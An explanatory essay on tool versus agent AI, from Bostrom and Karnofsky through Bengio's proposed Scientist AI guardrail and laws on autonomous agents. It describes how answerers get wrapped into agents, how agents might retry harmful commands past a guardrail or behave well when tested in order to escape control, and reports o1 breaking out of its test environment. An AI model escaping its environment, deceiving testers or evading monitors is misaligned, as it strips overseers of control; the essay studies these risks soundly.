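Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle as an AI that doesn't act in the world except by answering questions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set oracles beside three other types, which Katja Grace summarises in her reading guide *Superintelligence 15* and its sequel, *Superintelligence 16*. Applied to the conference trip, they are:

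- An oracle tells the user which flights and hotel would keep the trip under €900.
- A genie carries out one command and waits for the next. It books the trip and stops.
- A sovereign acts on its own, possibly for long-range aims. It runs the user's travel for years without asking.
- A tool is any system that its designers did not intend to behave in a goal-directed way.

An oracle can be a tool, or it can be an agent whose only action is to answer. A user might not notice the difference, but the agent could choose its answers for the effects they have. Bostrom pointed out that each type can more or less imitate the others, so they differ more in how people would control them than in what they could eventually achieve.

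Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which uses Google Maps as its model. A very capable tool would work like this:

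1. Work out from the user's request what counts as a good result.
2. Predict what each possible action would lead to, using a fixed set of data.
3. Score each prediction and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

An agent does the same, except that it carries out the action at the end. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because nothing in the program depends on whether the user takes its advice. A tool can misread a question and recommend a bad route, but the user can change the question or pick another route. He thought that nearly all software could already run as a tool, and that very capable AI probably could too.

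One objection was that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that it could treat its data as fixed and tell the user what else to collect, and why. Another objection was that some team would build an agent anyway to get ahead of its rivals. He answered that a team in such a hurry would also ignore any theory of how to give an AI safe goals, so the remedy was security to stop the team from launching the agent.

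### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, argued that a tool sounds simple only because it is described in English. He pointed out that no program can check every possible action. Even for Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that planned better than people would have to invent methods like this and write its own code, so its builders would face many of the same problems as the builders of an agent.

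Showing users a result they can evaluate is also harder than it looks. The full explanation for a chess program's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, its users may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Users could require explanations they understand, but the program would then have to choose explanations by their effect on the user.

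In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an AI tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. His death makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease without any spending on treatment.

Grace's guide suggests avoiding this by having a tool score plans by what would happen if somebody carried them out, rather than score messages by what would happen if somebody read them. Scoring messages rewards persuasion. When the tool scores plans, an excellent one beats a mediocre but appealing one, even if the excellent plan sounds too awful to follow. The patient's tool would compare treatments, so a frightening forecast would not be among its options.

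Grace's suggestion removes the pressure to deceive, but the user still has to spot what is wrong with a plan, which is very difficult. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, suggests both killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anybody would reject the first suggestion, but a plan to cure all diseases might have thousands of steps, and a user could easily miss a harmful one.

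Yudkowsky also argued, in an older passage that Grace quotes, that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think, since it has to pick useful thoughts out of a vast number of useless ones. Language models have weakened this argument. After pretraining, a model can explain how to move a database without having any tendency to move one. Something inside it may still steer towards a good answer, but that is very different from steering towards a particular state of a company's records.

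### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for picturing superintelligence as a large collection of AI services rather than as one mind with a utility function. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and another test the designs. In his view, the services together could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including develop better services, and none of them would need a long-term goal.

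For the database move, one service would write the plan, another would convert the dates and a third would compare the record counts. Each service could be quite goal-directed within its job, but its goal would end with the job.

The weak point is coordination. When batch 41 fails, a manager or another program has to notice and send the work back towards the original target. If a manager does this, the company has a set of tools, but work is slow over the weekend. If a program does it, the collection of services as a whole wants the outcome in Soares's behaviourist sense, even though no single service does.

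AI has developed partly as Drexler described. Companies run many short-lived AI instances, each with its own job, but these are usually copies of one very general model rather than separate specialised systems. Their limits therefore come from the prompt, tools and scaffold, which are easier to change than what a system has learned.

### Whether agents will outperform tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents even if tools are safer. Part of his argument is economic. If people have to approve every step, their speed limits the whole process. Suppose the database move takes 300 commands, the model needs 10 seconds for each, and the manager needs another 20 to approve it:

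| | Manager approves each command | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Model ten times as fast | 105 minutes | 5 minutes |

Human approval makes the original model take three times as long and the faster model 21 times as long. Keeping a person involved therefore slows AI by a larger factor as AI gets faster.

The person may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes chess contests in which people teamed up with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

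This argument is strong where speed matters and errors do little harm. It is weaker for a drug trial, where spending a day checking the plan adds little to a process that takes years. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remain.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its actions can choose what to learn from. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a fault. A tester who can choose which version to try next starts in the middle, rules out half the remaining versions with each test, and finds the fault in 10 tests. If someone else picked the versions at random, the tester would need about 680 tests on average to be certain which version introduced the fault.

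Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how big any advantage is.

Much of the learning advantage doesn't require a goal in the outside world. Nearly all language models select which parts of their input to focus computation on. Gwern counts this as an action, but it affects only the calculation. Even the search for the faulty version needs only a rule for picking the most informative test, and a person can run the tests. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI suggest experiments this way, choosing those that would most reduce its uncertainty between theories. It would learn more slowly than a system that ran its own experiments, but from equally well-chosen data.

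The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but unlike Gwern, he argues that intelligence comes mostly from training a large model to predict fixed data. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into this training, and says that a light "adapter" then turned the result into a useful chatbot.

Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so this figure is out of date. It is also a reason to doubt that a predictor will remain only a predictor. If the adapter takes only 0.1% of the computation, someone with a finished predictor can turn it into something else with little additional computation.

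### How an answerer becomes an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a company asks it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the company has. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the job than anyone on the staff. For almost any goal, the best plan could then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which might just have the company consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

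One commenter objected that a tool would stop if it were told to do a finite task and then stop. Armstrong replied that it could still suggest a plan that creates an agent before stopping. Other commenters pointed out that the tool would need to know about itself and consider changing itself as an option, and that its designers could exclude this.

Armstrong also says that the tool would be motivated to make people convert it into an agent, but this doesn't follow for a tool like Karnofsky's. Such a program ranks the conversion as the best option but has no goal of getting anyone to carry it out, so the danger is that the advice is good and someone follows it.

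People can also convert an answerer without any recommendation. Suppose a system does nothing but give probabilities, and somebody writes a short program around it:

1. Ask an ordinary language model for three commands that might come next in the database move.
2. Ask the answerer how likely the records are to arrive intact if each command runs. It gives 91%, 84% and 30%.
3. Run the command that got 91%.
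4. Add the output to the next question and start again.

The answerer here has no goal or memory, but the program always picks the highest number. As with the prompted model that Christiano and Kokotajlo discussed, the answerer and program together pursue an intact transfer.

This is still safer in one respect than an agent that learned its goals in training, because people can read the goal in the program. A company that keeps the answerer on its own servers can also watch for this pattern of questions and refuse to answer, but it can't do this with a stolen copy.

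### Predictions that change what they predict

An answerer can affect the world even if nobody builds a program around it. Suppose people ask how likely a bank is to fail this month, and the forecast becomes public:

| Published forecast | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Few withdraw their money | 5% |
| 90% | Most rush to withdraw it | 90% |

Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer one, yet its choice largely decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues note that training for long-term accuracy would be worse, since the system could improve its score by making the world more predictable.

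Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system a counterfactual question, such as how likely a bank is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. The forecast then can't affect the result, so the question has a single correct answer. But people do see the answer, and if a forecast of 30% starts a run on the bank, the real chance of failure will be higher. They would therefore have another copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer could do harm, without letting that copy change the answer.

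### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is true.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much simpler than working out the consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Programs became superhuman at Go by practising on games generated from the rules. In the same way, the world model would generate practice examples for the inference machine, which would then need less real-world data.

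The world model keeps many theories and weights each one by its prior (how simple it is) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable it makes the data). Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior.

Suppose an agent moving the database wants to delete an old table, and the log shows that something read the table last night. There are two theories, and the one about billing takes three more bits to describe:

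| | The table is an unused copy | The billing program needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 8 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing that log entry | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weight after seeing it | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that deletion does serious damage | 0% | 80% |

The inference machine averages over both theories and estimates the chance of serious damage at 0.25 × 80% = 20%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at zero.

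Scientist AI would also treat writing differently than a language model does. If a forum post says that backups are a waste of time, a language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote it, then consider possible explanations, such as that the claim is true or that the writer is wrong, joking or selling something. It is meant to estimate the probability that a statement is true separately from the probability that someone would make it.

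Several parts of the design are meant to keep goals from developing:

- **Isolated training.** The system learns from a fixed set of data, and training changes only its internal numbers. Nothing it does in the outside world can improve its score, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can raise its reward by changing its surroundings.
- **One right answer.** Every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no room to pick an answer for its effects. Questions that assume something impossible have no defined answer, so the system should refuse them.
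- **No memory between questions.** Each question goes to a fresh copy, so the system can't build up a picture of its own situation or carry out a plan over many answers.
- **A penalty for hidden agendas.** A theory that contained secret instructions would be longer. Just 10 extra bits would divide its prior by 1,024, and the instructions wouldn't help it explain the data.

These protections are strongest in theory, because training has only one right answer if it succeeds perfectly, and a real network will only approximate that answer. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but they concede that training can miss good theories altogether. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. When they wrote in 2025, researchers had tried the main training methods only on short theories in narrow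 fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

The lack of memory is also weaker protection than it sounds, because a program like the one that moves the database can itself keep the record.

### Using it to check agents

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for another AI. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action would break at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the deletion of the old table.

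People would have to choose the limit and define harm, and being too strict or too lenient would cause problems. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of safe commands, about 95% of database migrations with 300 commands will be interrupted at least once. If the limit is too lenient, an agent that tries many versions of a harmful command may find one that gets through. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so its developers would have to keep up with the companies that build the best agents.

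Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues also accept that people could misuse their proposed Scientist AI to develop weapons, produce propaganda or build an agent. They suggest using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but stress that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The design addresses accidental loss of control and helps much less against people who want to cause harm.

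Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported that LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusions depend on assumptions, and only experiments can show whether a large trained network meets them. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, as still building the honest guardrail.

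### Regulating planning and autonomy

The law might stop people from building dangerous agents if technical measures can't. In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These agents choose plans by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has a reason to remove people's control if those people might one day withhold its reward.

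They argue that safety tests wouldn't show whether an agent is safe. An agent capable enough to escape control may recognise a test and behave well, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would be dangerous. They therefore want governments to strictly control the resources needed to build these agents, such as computing power.

This would leave oracles and tools legal, but a regulator would struggle to distinguish them from prohibited systems. The same pretrained model can answer questions in one scaffold and run a project in another. METR's time horizons don't provide a legal test either, because they measure how much work an agent can finish, not how far into the future its goals extend.

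Existing laws don't ban agents, but two of them treat autonomy as a reason for closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, lists a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

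Companies, meanwhile, have moved quickly toward building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects examples from 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that the first agents might join the workforce that year, Microsoft devoted its developer conference to "the age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from a single demonstration. The supplement also argues that wanting a docile tool isn't enough to get one, because training an AI to be effective tends to give it initiative. During one test, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a fault that had made the task impossible.

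A ban on long-term planning agents would restrict what the largest AI companies are trying to build. A guardrail fits their plans better, since a company with thousands of agents could use one to check them. But a guardrail also makes agents easier to sell, so it may speed up the spread of agents that Bengio and colleagues would prefer to avoid.

Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models that can hack to be kept offline by default. An inspector can check an internet connection much more easily than a model's goals, and the rule would apply to tools and agents alike. But someone still has to set up the connection correctly, and that step failed in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents.
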